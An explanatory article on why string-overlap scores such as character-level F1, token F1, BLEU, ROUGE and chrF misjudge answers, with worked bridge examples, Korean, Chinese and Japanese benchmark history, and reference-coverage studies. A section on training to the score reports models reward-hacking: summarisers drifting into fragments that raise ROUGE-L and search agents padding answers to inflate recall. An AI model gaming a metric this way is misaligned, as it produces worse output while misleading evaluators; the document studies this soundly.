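# Why character-level F1 and other string-overlap scores fail when many wordings are correct

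## What do overlap scores measure, and why are they used?

An overlap score grades a text by how much of its wording it shares with another text. Developers use these scores to test question-answering, translation and summarisation systems. A person writes a good answer in advance, the system produces its own, and a short program compares the two strings and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The best-known overlap scores are character-level F1, token-level F1, BLEU, ROUGE and chrF. They are older than most of today's large language models (programs that write text after training on very large amounts of it), and several are still part of the standard tests for those models.

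The method works well for questions like "In which year did the bridge open?", which has one answer that almost everybody would write the same way. But many different sentences answer "Why did the city close the bridge?" equally well, and the program has only the one reference answer that somebody wrote down.

### Exact match and F1

The reference answer is the text that someone wrote or approved in advance, and the candidate answer is the text being graded. The simplest comparison is exact match, which gives 1 if the candidate equals the reference after light clean-up of case and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It gives no credit for near misses, so if the reference is "5 days", the candidate "for 5 days" scores 0, the same as an unrelated answer.

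F1 gives partial credit by combining two fractions. Precision is the share of the candidate that also occurs in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that also occurs in the candidate. Either one alone is easy to inflate. A candidate that pastes in a whole encyclopedia article will have recall close to 1, and a candidate of one word that is likely to be in the reference can have a precision of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays near the lower value, so F1 is high only when both are high.

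In character-level F1 the units are single characters. Call the candidate C and the reference R, and write |C| and |R| for their lengths in characters. For each character x, take the smaller of its two counts, and add these up to get the number of shared characters, m:

$$m=\sum_x \min\big(\text{count}_x(C),\ \text{count}_x(R)\big)$$

$$P=\frac{m}{|C|},\qquad \text{Rec}=\frac{m}{|R|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,P\,\text{Rec}}{P+\text{Rec}}=\frac{2m}{|C|+|R|}$$

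Taking the minimum treats each text as a multiset of characters, a collection in which repeats count but order doesn't. If the candidate has four s's and the reference has two, two of them match.

Token-level F1 is the same calculation over words. The usual procedure comes from SQuAD, an English reading-comprehension dataset whose scoring script ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". When a question has several reference answers, evaluators commonly score the candidate against each and keep the highest score. The test score is the average over all questions.

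### One question, four answers

Suppose the reference answer to "Why did the city close the bridge?" is "the bridge was unsafe", which has 18 letters. Only one of the four candidates below is right.

"Crossing it was dangerous" is correct. It has 22 letters, and 13 of them match letters in the reference: r, i, n, g, t, w, d, e and u once each, and s and a twice each. The reference has 18 letters, so character-level F1 is 2 × 13 / (22 + 18), or 0.65.

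"She bought fresh bread" is unrelated to the question, but 14 of its 19 letters match letters in the reference because English sentences mostly use the same few common letters. Its F1 is 28/37, or 0.76, which is higher than the correct answer's score.

"The bridge was safe" contradicts the reference, "the bridge was unsafe", but it scores 32/34, or 0.94, because all 16 of its letters occur in the reference and only the u and the n are missing. "Bridge unsafe the was" has the reference's words in a different order, so all 18 letters match and it scores 1.00.

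Token-level F1 handles some of these cases better. With "the" removed, the reference has three words, "bridge", "was" and "unsafe". The bread sentence shares none of them, so its score drops to 0. The correct answer has four words and shares only "was", so it gets 2/7, or 0.29. "The bridge was safe" shares two words of three and gets 0.67. The shuffled reference still gets 1.00 because token-level F1 ignores word order, just as character-level F1 ignores letter order.

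### Scores that look at order

Other overlap scores do take some account of order, and they differ in how much.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Tools often convert it to a similarity by dividing by the length of the longer string and subtracting from 1. It is sensitive to character order but gives important and trivial characters the same weight. Ragas, a toolkit for testing language-model applications, offers this similarity as a metric that needs no language model. In an example from its documentation, the reference puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the response puts it in India. Turning "Paris" into "India" takes four substitutions in a 37-character sentence, so the similarity is 1 − 4/37, or 0.89.

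ROUGE is a family of scores from research on summarisation. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes precision, recall and F1 from its length. In the shuffled answer, at most two of the four words are still in their original order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.50. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

BLEU comes from machine translation and compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n, it computes the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference, with repeats capped as in F1. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced by a penalty if the candidate is too short. BLEU only checks word order within runs of up to four words, so many rearrangements of a long sentence leave the score unchanged. A geometric mean is zero if any of its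 terms is zero, so plain BLEU works poorly on single short sentences. All four bridge candidates score 0 because none contains the reference's only four-word run. BLEU is normally computed over a whole test set, with the counts pooled.

chrF applies the n-gram idea to characters. The documentation of oxibonsai, an evaluation library in the Rust programming language, sets out the calculation: take precision and recall for character runs of each length from 1 to 6, average the six precisions, average the six recalls, and combine the two averages as

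$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,\text{Rec}}{\beta^2 P+\text{Rec}},\qquad \beta=2$$

where β = 2 conventionally means that recall matters twice as much as precision. For the shuffled bridge answer, again without spaces, the candidate shares 18 of 18 single letters, 15 of 17 pairs, 11 of 16 triples, then 7 of 15, 4 of 14 and 2 of 13 for the longer runs. The average is 0.58, and since the two texts are equally long, precision, recall and chrF all come to that figure. "The bridge was safe" has an average precision of 0.81 and an average recall of 0.71, which gives 0.73. The bread sentence and the correct answer share almost nothing with the reference beyond single letters, and their scores collapse.

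| Candidate | Is it right? | Character F1 | Token F1 | chrF | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge unsafe the was | scrambled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| the bridge was safe | no, the opposite | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| she bought fresh bread | no, unrelated | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| crossing it was dangerous | yes | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Character-level F1 and chrF rank the correct answer last. Token-level F1 and ROUGE-L rank it above the bread sentence and below the other two. Accounting for order lowers the scrambled answer's score, but all four metrics give the answer that contradicts the reference a much higher score than the correct answer.

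### Why anyone counted characters

Researchers adopted the character-level score for languages in which the word-level score fails.

Token-level F1 requires splitting text into words, and the SQuAD script does this at spaces. In Korean, spaces separate larger chunks, which often hold a noun together with endings that English would express as separate words. *KorQuAD1.0* (Lim, Kim and Lee, 2019), a Korean counterpart of SQuAD with more than 70,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, gives an example. One question asks how many days some people waited. The reference is 5일간 ("for 5 days") and the prediction is 5일 ("5 days"). In English the two phrases share two words, and token-level F1 is 80%. In Korean each phrase is a single chunk and the chunks differ, so the score is 0%. Character-level F1 is 80%, because the prediction has two characters, the reference has three, and they share two. Splitting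 the text into morphemes (the smallest units that carry meaning) was the obvious alternative, but Lim and colleagues had no program that did this perfectly, so they used characters as a practical way to restore partial credit.

The two baseline systems that Lim and colleagues tested show how much the extra credit matters. S3-Net and BERT, both neural models, matched the reference exactly almost equally often, 71.52% and 71.68% of the time. Their character-level F1 scores were nearly seven points apart, at 82.99% and 89.76%, so BERT's inexact answers overlapped more with the reference. When a second group of people answered the test questions, their answers matched the reference exactly only 80.17% of the time and reached an F1 of 91.20%. Two people who choose the same fact from a passage still often disagree about where the answer begins and ends.

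Chinese shows the same failure at larger scale. Engländer, Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *M2QA*, tested several models on questions in German, Turkish and Chinese and first used the ordinary SQuAD script throughout. Chinese does not require spaces between words, and where a text has none, the script treats a whole answer as one long token, so token-level F1 becomes the same as exact match. On Chinese creative writing, the multilingual model Aya 23 scored 35.44 on both. After Engländer and colleagues used a program to divide the Chinese text into words, the same model's F1 rose to 50.30. The largest jump was 28 points, for a version of GPT-3.5 on news articles (18.86 to 46.87). Segmenting the text fixes the missing spaces but makes the segmenter's mistakes part of the score. The alternative is to count characters, which gives credit for some accidental matches.

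*JaQuAD* (Byun et al., 2022), a Japanese dataset of 39,696 questions, followed the Korean precedent and argued that this was safe. Japanese uses thousands of kanji, characters of Chinese origin that each have their own meaning, so two phrases with different meanings are unlikely to share many of them by chance. In the paper's example, the reference is ドイツ系住民処遇問題, "treatment problem of German residents", and the wrong prediction is 処遇問題に対し民族自決主義, "self-determination for treatment problem". The phrases have 10 and 13 characters and share five, so F1 is 10/23, or 43.5%. Their English translations share two words and get 44.4%. Four of the five shared characters spell "treatment problem", which appears in both phrases, and only 民, "people", is a coincidence.

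The argument holds for kanji. It is weaker for kana, the few dozen phonetic signs used for grammatical endings and many loanwords, and it fails for a 26-letter alphabet, as the bread sentence shows. JaQuAD's answers are also short, averaging 3.3 tokens with only 4.1% longer than eight, so few stray matches can build up.

KorQuAD and JaQuAD are also extractive, which means the system has to copy its answer from the passage, and the reference is a span of that same passage. The system cannot use a synonym that the passage lacks or rephrase the sentence. Partial credit is mostly needed for answers that start or end a few characters too early or too late, and counting shared characters is a reasonable way to score those.

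### Where the score is in use now

Japanese evaluations have since applied the score to systems that write freely. Much of that work uses llm-jp-eval, an open-source tool. In *llm-jp-eval*, Han, 植田 and colleagues (2024) converted twelve existing Japanese datasets to text generation, so that nearly all of them could be graded the same way, by comparing the generated string with the reference. They used character-level F1 for three: JSQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages; NIILC, whose questions can be answered from an encyclopedia; and JEMHopQA, whose answers require combining several facts. Each prompt in the tests included four solved examples, which presumably encourage answers as short as the references, but the model no longer has to copy a span.

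The same tool runs the Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone can submit a model, according to Miyao's *Assessing the Japanese Language Understanding Capabilities of LLMs* (2025). The leaderboard's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes tasks named "jemhopqa_char_f1" and "jsquad_char_f1".

A second ranking comes from the Swallow Project, a Japanese group that develops language models and compares them with others from around the world. According to its site, which has a change log running to May 2026, the project uses character-level F1 on JEMHopQA, NIILC and JSQuAD to test pre-trained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. It scores their summaries by ROUGE-2 and their translations by BLEU. It no longer uses character-level F1 for post-trained models, the kind people chat with.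 Those models were still tested on JEMHopQA in August 2025, but an October update removed it and added another Japanese knowledge test, scored by accuracy. The log doesn't include a reason, so the removal is weak evidence that anyone had lost confidence in the score. In February 2026 the project added translation, scored by BLEU, to the tests for post-trained models.

SB Intuitions' *Metric*, a documentation page for the evaluation library FlexEval, includes a function called CharF1 whose current code differs from its description. According to the description, the function calculates how many characters of the output are included in the expected output. The code instead calls `fuzz.ratio`, a function from a fuzzy string-matching library. This function uses the F1 formula 2m/(|C|+|R|), but m is the length of the longest sequence of characters that both texts contain in the same order, so characters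 that match out of order don't count.

The shuffled bridge answer scores 0.62 in the order-sensitive version, compared with 1.00 under the multiset formula, because only 13 of its 21 characters line up when spaces are kept, as they are by default in the code. The score for "The bridge was safe" barely changes, at 0.95. On KorQuAD's example, both versions give 80%. On JaQuAD's, the order-sensitive version lowers the score from 43.5% to 34.8%, because 民 comes before "treatment problem" in one phrase and after it in the other, so it no longer counts as a match. This removes the coincidental match that So and colleagues had pointed to, which arguably makes the order-sensitive version the better score in that case. The two versions are still different scores with the same name, and the order-sensitive one is never higher.

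llm-jp-eval may do the same as FlexEval. Its dependency list, as mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, includes fuzzywuzzy, a library that provides the same function, but the list doesn't show how llm-jp-eval uses it. Anyone comparing character-level F1 figures from two rankings should first read the code behind both, or score a scrambled reference with each and compare the results.

### The case for overlap scores

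The strongest reason to use overlap scores is that they cost almost nothing, run in seconds on an ordinary laptop, and can be repeated after every change to a model. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) describes the ideal test as asking several people to rate the text a system writes. That takes skilled raters and elaborate guidelines, and a team that had to wait a few days for results after every small change would progress very slowly.

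It is also repeatable. The same code gives the same two strings the same score next year or in another laboratory, and it doesn't depend on a model that a supplier may update or withdraw. Miyao presents the absence of language models as judges in llm-jp-eval as "ensuring objectivity", and Han and colleagues list biases that can arise when one model grades another, including how the answers are presented, how wordy they are, and how similar the judge is to the model under test. These concerns are real, but "objective" here means only that nobody's opinion enters after the reference is written. A score can be objective in that sense and still rank bread above a dangerous crossing. Miyao's group also maintains a separate tool, llm-jp-judge, which uses a language model to grade answers to open-ended instructions and questions about Japanese culture.

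Overlap scores can also rank systems sensibly when their quality is far apart. Han and colleagues tested three sizes of the OpenCALM model, with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Average character-level F1 rose with size, as expected, from 0.213 to 0.258 to 0.366 on the two question-answering datasets and from 0.222 to 0.418 to 0.564 on reading comprehension. An average over many questions can rank models correctly even when many individual grades are wrong, provided the errors affect all the models about equally. That is plausible for three models from the same family that answer in the same terse style, but much less so when one model answers in three words and another in a full sentence.

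Researchers seem to keep using these scores more because they are convenient than because they are accurate. Sai and colleagues plotted yearly citations of BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics and marked the years when major criticisms appeared, several of which showed that the scores agreed poorly with human ratings. The criticisms had no visible effect on adoption. Researchers went on to use them for newer tasks the scores weren't designed for, such as image captioning and dialogue, because they had no other feasible option.

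## Why can a scrambled or false answer get a high score?

Character-level F1 depends only on how often each character occurs in the two texts, so two candidates with the same character counts get the same score against any reference. The score is 2m/(|C|+|R|), where m is the number of shared characters and |C| and |R| are the lengths of the candidate and the reference. Since m can't exceed either length, the score is 1 only when m equals both lengths, which makes the candidate an anagram of the reference.

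"The bridge was unsafe" has 18 letters, including three e's, two a's and two s's. The number of different letter strings that score 1 against it is

$$\frac{18!}{3!\,2!\,2!}\approx 2.7\times 10^{14}$$

and almost all of them are gibberish. Token-level F1 ignores the order of words in the same way. Ten different words can stand in 3,628,800 orders, and every order gets the same score. Some reorderings are fluent sentences that happen to be false: if the reference is "Germany beat Brazil", the candidate "Brazil beat Germany" scores 1.00 on both metrics.

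Some researchers have changed the calculation to avoid this. *MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about meeting transcripts, has long answers copied from the transcript, and its F1 counts a predicted word as a match only if it is the same word at the same place in the transcript. This works only for copied answers, because the words in an answer that a system writes itself have no position in a source. For *ParaNames*, a collection of names in some 400 languages, Sälevä and Lignos (2022) scored name translation with an F1 based on the longest common subsequence so that anagrams would not score high.

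### Unrelated sentences start from a high score

Unrelated English sentences share most of their letters, as "She bought fresh bread" showed, so they get high character-level F1 scores. No one seems to have published a measurement of this baseline for ordinary English sentences, but the scores are easy to calculate for a few pairs. Three of the news-style example sentences in *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022), a dataset for testing translation metrics, are 91 to 94 letters long. They deal with pain medication that a competition forbids, duty-free imports from Central America, and the effect of hormones on a baby's lungs. The three possible pairs have character-level F1 scores of 0.77, 0.78 and 0.80, but token-level scores of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.00.

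Three pairs are a tiny sample, but a rough calculation gives similar results. If two texts of equal length draw their letters at random with the usual English frequencies, the expected F1 is about 0.76 at 100 letters and 0.92 at 1,000. Longer texts score higher because the difference between their counts of a given letter grows only with the square root of the length, so it shrinks as a share of the whole. Two long, unrelated essays of the same length would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The lengths must be similar, though, because a candidate twice as long as the reference can't score above 0.67.

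When unrelated text scores high, only a narrow range is left for telling good answers from bad ones. If unrelated sentences get 0.78, then 0.89 is only halfway between chance and a perfect match. Sälevä and Lignos saw a similar compression even with their order-sensitive F1. Their model translated Hebrew names into English exactly right 15% of the time and Swedish names 88% of the time, yet the F1 scores were 84.58 and 97.15 out of 100. They concluded that F1 may be the least discriminating of the metrics they used. Some of this compression is reasonable, since a name with one wrong vowel is nearly right.

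Chance matches add much less to the score when text is mostly kanji, as So and colleagues argued. In their JaQuAD example, a wrong answer scored 43.5%, and the single chance match, 民, contributed only 2/23, or about 9 points.

### What n-grams fix

Counting runs of several characters or words removes most of the score that unrelated sentences get from shared letters, because such sentences rarely share a run of six letters. Single letters are only one of the six run lengths that chrF averages over, so the bread sentence got 0.17.

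Comparing n-grams also detects wholesale scrambling. Karpinska and colleagues made one controlled change to each of 1,000 machine translations into English and checked whether a metric scored the changed version below the original. When they shuffled all the words, BLEU and chrF scored the result lower every time.

An n-gram score still ignores the order in which the n-grams appear, though it depends on the order inside each one. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024), which uses chrF to choose between translations, defines the score over "bags of n-grams", or tallies of how often each n-gram occurs.

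Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how much freedom this leaves under BLEU. Their example is a machine translation of a news sentence about a man boarding a plane to Miami. It has 18 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which form 17 adjacent pairs. Ten of these pairs occur in at least one of the four reference translations. Cutting the sentence between the tokens of the other seven pairs leaves eight blocks, including "he was", "to the American plane" and the single word "taken".

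The blocks can go in any order without lowering the score. A run of two, three or four words can match a reference only if every pair inside it also matches, so no matching run crosses a cut. Moving a block whole keeps all the matches inside it, the length stays the same, and a new neighbour can only add a match by luck. In general, a candidate with k tokens and b matching pairs has k − b blocks, which gives at least

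$$(k-b)!\;=\;(18-10)!\;=\;8!\;=\;40{,}320$$

arrangements that score at least as well as the original. Callison-Burch and colleagues made the same calculation for the output of the system with the second-best BLEU score in a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency. Some of its sentences had more than 10<sup>73</sup> arrangements, which takes at least 55 blocks.

Some words can also be replaced without changing the score. "When" and "taken" appear in none of the four references, so they add nothing to the score, and Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would give the same result.

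These numbers measure how many texts get the same BLEU score, but they don't show that scrambled texts score high. If the original matched poorly, all of its rearrangements score poorly too. The paper acknowledges that the number of possible arrangements also shrinks as the candidate improves. A candidate that copies a reference has no unmatched pairs and forms one block, so only one arrangement is left. The argument is strongest for long candidates of middling quality.

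### Moving a long phrase

chrF has a related weakness, because its longest run is only six characters. Take the reference "The inspectors found the cracks after the bridge closed" and the candidate "The bridge closed after the inspectors found the cracks". The candidate reverses the order of events, and with it any suggestion about why the bridge closed. Without spaces, which chrF ignores, each sentence has 47 letters. The only runs that fail to match are the few that cross a join between the moved parts: none of the single letters, one of the 46 pairs, two of the 45 triples, then three of 44, five of 43 and seven of 42. The average of the six shares is 0.93.

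The same candidate scores 0.64 on BLEU and 0.56 on ROUGE-L, so both drop more than chrF does. The loss under chrF shrinks as the text gets longer, because the number of character runs broken at the joins stays fixed. A 100-letter candidate that swaps the two halves of the reference scores about 0.97 on chrF.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

All these scores give every unit the same weight. If a ten-word answer matches the reference exactly, adding "not" lowers its token-level F1 only to 20/21, or about 0.95, the same as adding "very". The drop is smaller for longer answers, so one word can make a long answer false and barely change its score.

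The table below shows four such edits. The first two come from DEMETR, with the unedited sentence as the reference. The figures ignore punctuation.

| Reference | Candidate | Character F1 | Token F1 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a consulate opened in 1979 (20-word sentence) | the same sentence with 1997 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| a committee recommended a resignation (23-word sentence) | the same sentence with "didn't recommend" | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
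| Germany beat Brazil | Brazil beat Germany | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| The inspectors found the cracks after the bridge closed | The bridge closed after the inspectors found the cracks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The wrong year gets a perfect character-level score because 1997 has the same digits as 1979. The only low score in the table is from chrF on a three-word sentence, where the joins between words make up a large share of the text.

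Karpinska and colleagues measured how often such errors lower the score. Their "critical" edits include negations, antonyms, and wrong names, numbers and pronouns. BLEU scored the damaged translation below the original only 80% of the time, and chrF did so 91% of the time. Ties counted as failures. Many of the failures probably occur because the original translation used a word that the reference lacks, so replacing that word with its opposite doesn't lower the score.

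Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, kept each translation fixed and damaged the reference, using translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Adding or removing a negation in the reference lowered chrF by an average of 5.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 19.7 for typing errors and 26.9 for replacing the reference with a neighbouring sentence from the same document. The typing errors were heavy, covering 30, 60 or 90 percent of the reference, but even the lightest level lowered chrF by 13.0 points. Readers can understand most misspelled words, but a missing "not" gives them the wrong fact.

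In practice, the most frequent words influence a test-set score most, and these are often the words that matter least. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) treated one set of human-written image captions as a system's output and altered it. Replacing the word "people" throughout lowered BLEU and ROUGE by less than 0.4 points. Removing every "a" cut BLEU by 53.8 percent, though the captions still described the pictures, if clumsily.

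### What happens when a system is trained to raise the score

Scrambled answers are unlikely in practice, because a system that learned to write from human text, and that nobody tuned to the metric, has no reason to produce them. Callison-Burch and colleagues called their argument "a theoretical point" and said that they had constructed the variants artificially. False answers are more likely, since wrong years and swapped names are ordinary mistakes.

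The objection weakens once developers use the score as a target. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of text that score well, so if bad text can score well, the model may learn to write it. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score can have a similar but milder effect, without any training.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) gives an early example of training that raised a model's overlap score but made its summaries less readable. The model was first trained to predict the next word of human summaries of news articles, then trained further with ROUGE-L as the reward. This raised its ROUGE-L on the test set from 35.49 to 39.08. Five people rated the readability of each summary from 1 to 10 for 100 articles, and the average fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary, of an article about a racing driver, began well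 but ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps" and the word "And" on its own. Its ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared single words, was 50.00, against 41.58 for the more readable summary from the original model.

In the same experiment, a third model was trained both to maximize ROUGE-L and to predict human wording. Its ROUGE-L score was 36.90, lower than the reward-only model's, but its readability score was 7.04, the best of the three. Learning to predict human wording seems to have kept the model from producing the fragments that score well on ROUGE-L.

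Later work on summaries found the same pattern. *Answers Unite!* (2019) reported that summaries trained on ROUGE-L often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a text, and the experimenters kept the one that scored best on a given metric, without training the model on that metric. People rated the summaries chosen by ROUGE lower than those chosen by a model trained on human preferences, and the quality of the ROUGE choices began to fall much sooner as the number of summaries grew. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (Mu and Lim, 2022) showed that deliberately broken sentences could outscore leading summarisation systems on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

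More recent experiments train search agents, language models that look things up before giving a short answer, and the choice of reward changes how these agents fail. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding token-level recall alone, and the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant text because adding text never lowers recall. They tried a length penalty that applied only to answers more than eight times as long as the reference. A reward from another language model, which judged whether the answer agreed with the reference, worked much better.

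F1 includes precision, so padding an answer lowers its score. *ZeroSearch* (2025) adopted F1 for that reason, after a reward described as exact match led to very long answers. A strict exact match would give such answers 0, so the reward may have checked only whether the answer contained the reference. *R1-Searcher* (2025) found that F1 worked better as a reward than exact match, though F1 led to longer responses.

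Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got the opposite result. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with F1 and with exact match as the reward, then tested both versions on seven question-answering datasets. The model trained on F1 got 39.1% of answers exactly right, against 42.2% for the one trained on exact match. It also scored lower on F1 itself, at 0.471 against 0.496. Its answers were slightly longer, and its training sometimes collapsed because the model stopped answering, which earned the same zero reward as a wrong answer.

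Xu and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever the model didn't search and another 0.1 whenever it didn't answer. With those penalties, the F1-trained model overtook the other one, with 42.9% of its answers exactly right and an F1 of 0.525. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against word overlap itself, since a wrong answer also earns zero under exact match. The lack of such penalties may also explain the disagreement with *R1-Searcher*, which combined F1 with strict rewards for following the required format. In both cases, F1 worked well once other rules limited what the model could do. These answers are also only a few words long, which leaves little room for the decay seen in summaries.

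The best evidence against the worry comes from longer text. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as the reward for training models to follow general instructions, most of them writing tasks. The model wrote eight responses to each instruction, and training favoured those that scored higher on BLEU than the rest. The paper compared the results with those from training on a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

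On four tests of instruction following, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 34.3 before training, 44.6 after training on BLEU and 45.9 after training on the reward model. Training on random rewards gave 35.3, so the gain came from BLEU. Two smaller comparisons with other starting models also gave close scores, 33.8 against 36.2 and 32.2 against 31.6.

A language model graded all four tests, so Chang and colleagues also asked two people to compare 120 pairs of responses. One judged the BLEU-trained response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both were co-authors, though they didn't know which model had written which response, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The result is still far from the collapse in readability seen in 2017.

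Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The amount of training probably matters too. They made one pass through 5,000 examples with small adjustments, starting from models that already wrote fluently, so the models may never have produced anything like the broken text that BLEU would reward. The experiment shows that limited training on BLEU can be safe, but not what would happen with much more. Chang and colleagues also warn that BLEU is a weak reward for tasks where correct answers vary widely in wording, such as mathematical reasoning, and that its usefulness depends on the quality of the references.

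## Why does a faithful rewording get a low score, and do more references help?

A reference answer is one of many correct wordings. For example, the reference for "Why did the city close the bridge?" might be "because inspectors found serious cracks". "Because" could have been "since", "as" or "for", and "inspectors" could have been "engineers", "surveyors" or "examiners". The other three words have substitutes too. If each word has four options and the choices are independent, there are 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, correct wordings of this answer. One of them, "since surveyors spotted dangerous fractures", shares no words with the reference, so its token-level F1 is 0.

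A correct wording picked at random matches each word of the reference a quarter of the time, so its average F1 is 0.25. Writing more references and keeping the highest score raises the average to 0.45 with four references, which cover 0.4% of the wordings, and to 0.78 with a hundred random ones. But the false answer "because inspectors found no cracks" says the opposite of the original reference and still scores 0.80, because it shares four of its five words with that reference. Adding references can't lower that score, so even with a hundred, the average correct wording scores slightly below the false answer.

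### How many wordings one sentence has

Real sentences have far more than 1,024 correct versions. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to write down all the correct English translations of 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. They thought that metrics such as BLEU failed only because they had too few references. With every correct translation available, a program could count the edits between a candidate and the nearest correct translation, and a perfect candidate would need none.

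Nobody can type billions of sentences, so the annotators typed alternatives for small phrases and combined them. For a Spanish phrase that means "the Italian prime minister", an annotator would enter "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government" once, then reuse the set in both "the Italian ..." and "the ... of Italy". Because the alternatives multiply, the median Arabic sentence had about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> translations and the median Chinese sentence about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> when all the annotators' work was merged, which is what nineteen or twenty independent four-way choices would give.

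Each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu recommended two or three annotators. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 sentences would take at least 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

The networks were still incomplete, even though adding a third annotator changed the measured distances by no more than 1%. When Dreyer and Marcu compared the networks with translations that other people had made independently, the nearest version in the network differed on average by 19% of the sentence's words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, or roughly five and eight words in a 24-word sentence. About half of the differences were trivial, such as an optional "the" or "of", "this" for "that", or a second spelling of a name.

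### When one answer can replace another

A translator has to keep the content of the source sentence, so only the wording varies. Someone answering a question can also include more or less detail, which makes it harder to say when two answers are equally good. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, gave a definition. A candidate can stand in for the reference if it meets two conditions, both judged in light of the question and the passage:

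1. It contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

Bulian and colleagues then applied the definition to SQuAD. Several question-answering models answered its questions. When an answer didn't exactly match a reference, raters saw it alongside the question, the passage and the reference, and decided whether it could replace the reference. The study collected more than 23,000 ratings, and two raters who saw the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

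The raters judged 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent. The figure was 69.9% for questions from SQuAD's training set and about 45% for the development set, because there the raters saw only candidates that matched none of up to six references. Exact match rejected many good answers even though a model had copied them from a passage, which leaves little room for rewording.

| Question (shortened) | Reference | Candidate | Token F1 | Can it replace the reference? |
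|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0.00 | yes |
| Did Tesla graduate from the university? | no | He never graduated from the university | 0.00 | yes |
| Why is Warsaw's flora so rich in species? | location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | 0.14 | yes |
| Which types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | yes |
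| What is Southern California's weather like, apart from the sun? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
| How do people believe NP and co-NP are related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | no |

The last row is about classes of computational problems. The candidate is a different conjecture from the reference, but it scores high because they share five of six words. Three of the four acceptable answers in the table score lower than both unacceptable ones.

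The teachers row shows why equivalence depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only because the question already asks about teachers. If the question were "Who signed the letter?", the same two strings would be different answers. A metric that receives only the two strings can't distinguish these cases. The passage matters less often than the question. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 random examples and found that only 2 or 3 percent required a close look at the passage.

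Equivalence in this sense is also asymmetric. The long answer about Warsaw's flora deserves full credit because it improves on the reference "location". If the long answer were the reference, "location" would leave out nearly everything that explains the flora. F1 is 0.14 either way, because swapping the candidate and the reference only swaps precision and recall. Bulian and colleagues trained a classifier on their ratings, and a symmetric version was about five points less accurate.

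They also found that, among answers with any overlap, raters accepted a similar proportion at low and high F1 scores, so an answer that scores 0.6 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 0.3. When an F1 of at least 0.5 counted as "equivalent", F1 matched the raters' judgments on 76% of the test pairs. Tuning the threshold on the training ratings raised that to 83%.

### What extra references add

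More references help most with short answers copied from a text. Such an answer has only a few sensible start and end points in the passage, so a few annotators find most of them. SQuAD's development questions have three references on average, and Bulian and colleagues scored the same predictions against one reference and then against all of them. F1 rose by about 7.5 points for each of three systems. For XLNet, a neural model, it went from 86.63 to 94.15. XLNet's accuracy according to the human ratings was 96.67, so F1 was ten points too low with one reference and 2.5 points too low with all of them.

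Extra references also help when a metric scores single sentences. Dreyer and Marcu compared BLEU with the amount of editing a person needed to correct each machine translation. With four references instead of one, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.68 for Arabic and from 0.46 to 0.61 for Chinese. Their own networks of billions of translations reached 0.64 for Arabic and 0.71 for Chinese, so for Arabic, four references did about as well as billions. The sample had only 82 sentences per language, too few to settle small differences. For documents of 64 sentences, one reference and four both gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, because errors on single sentences averaged out.

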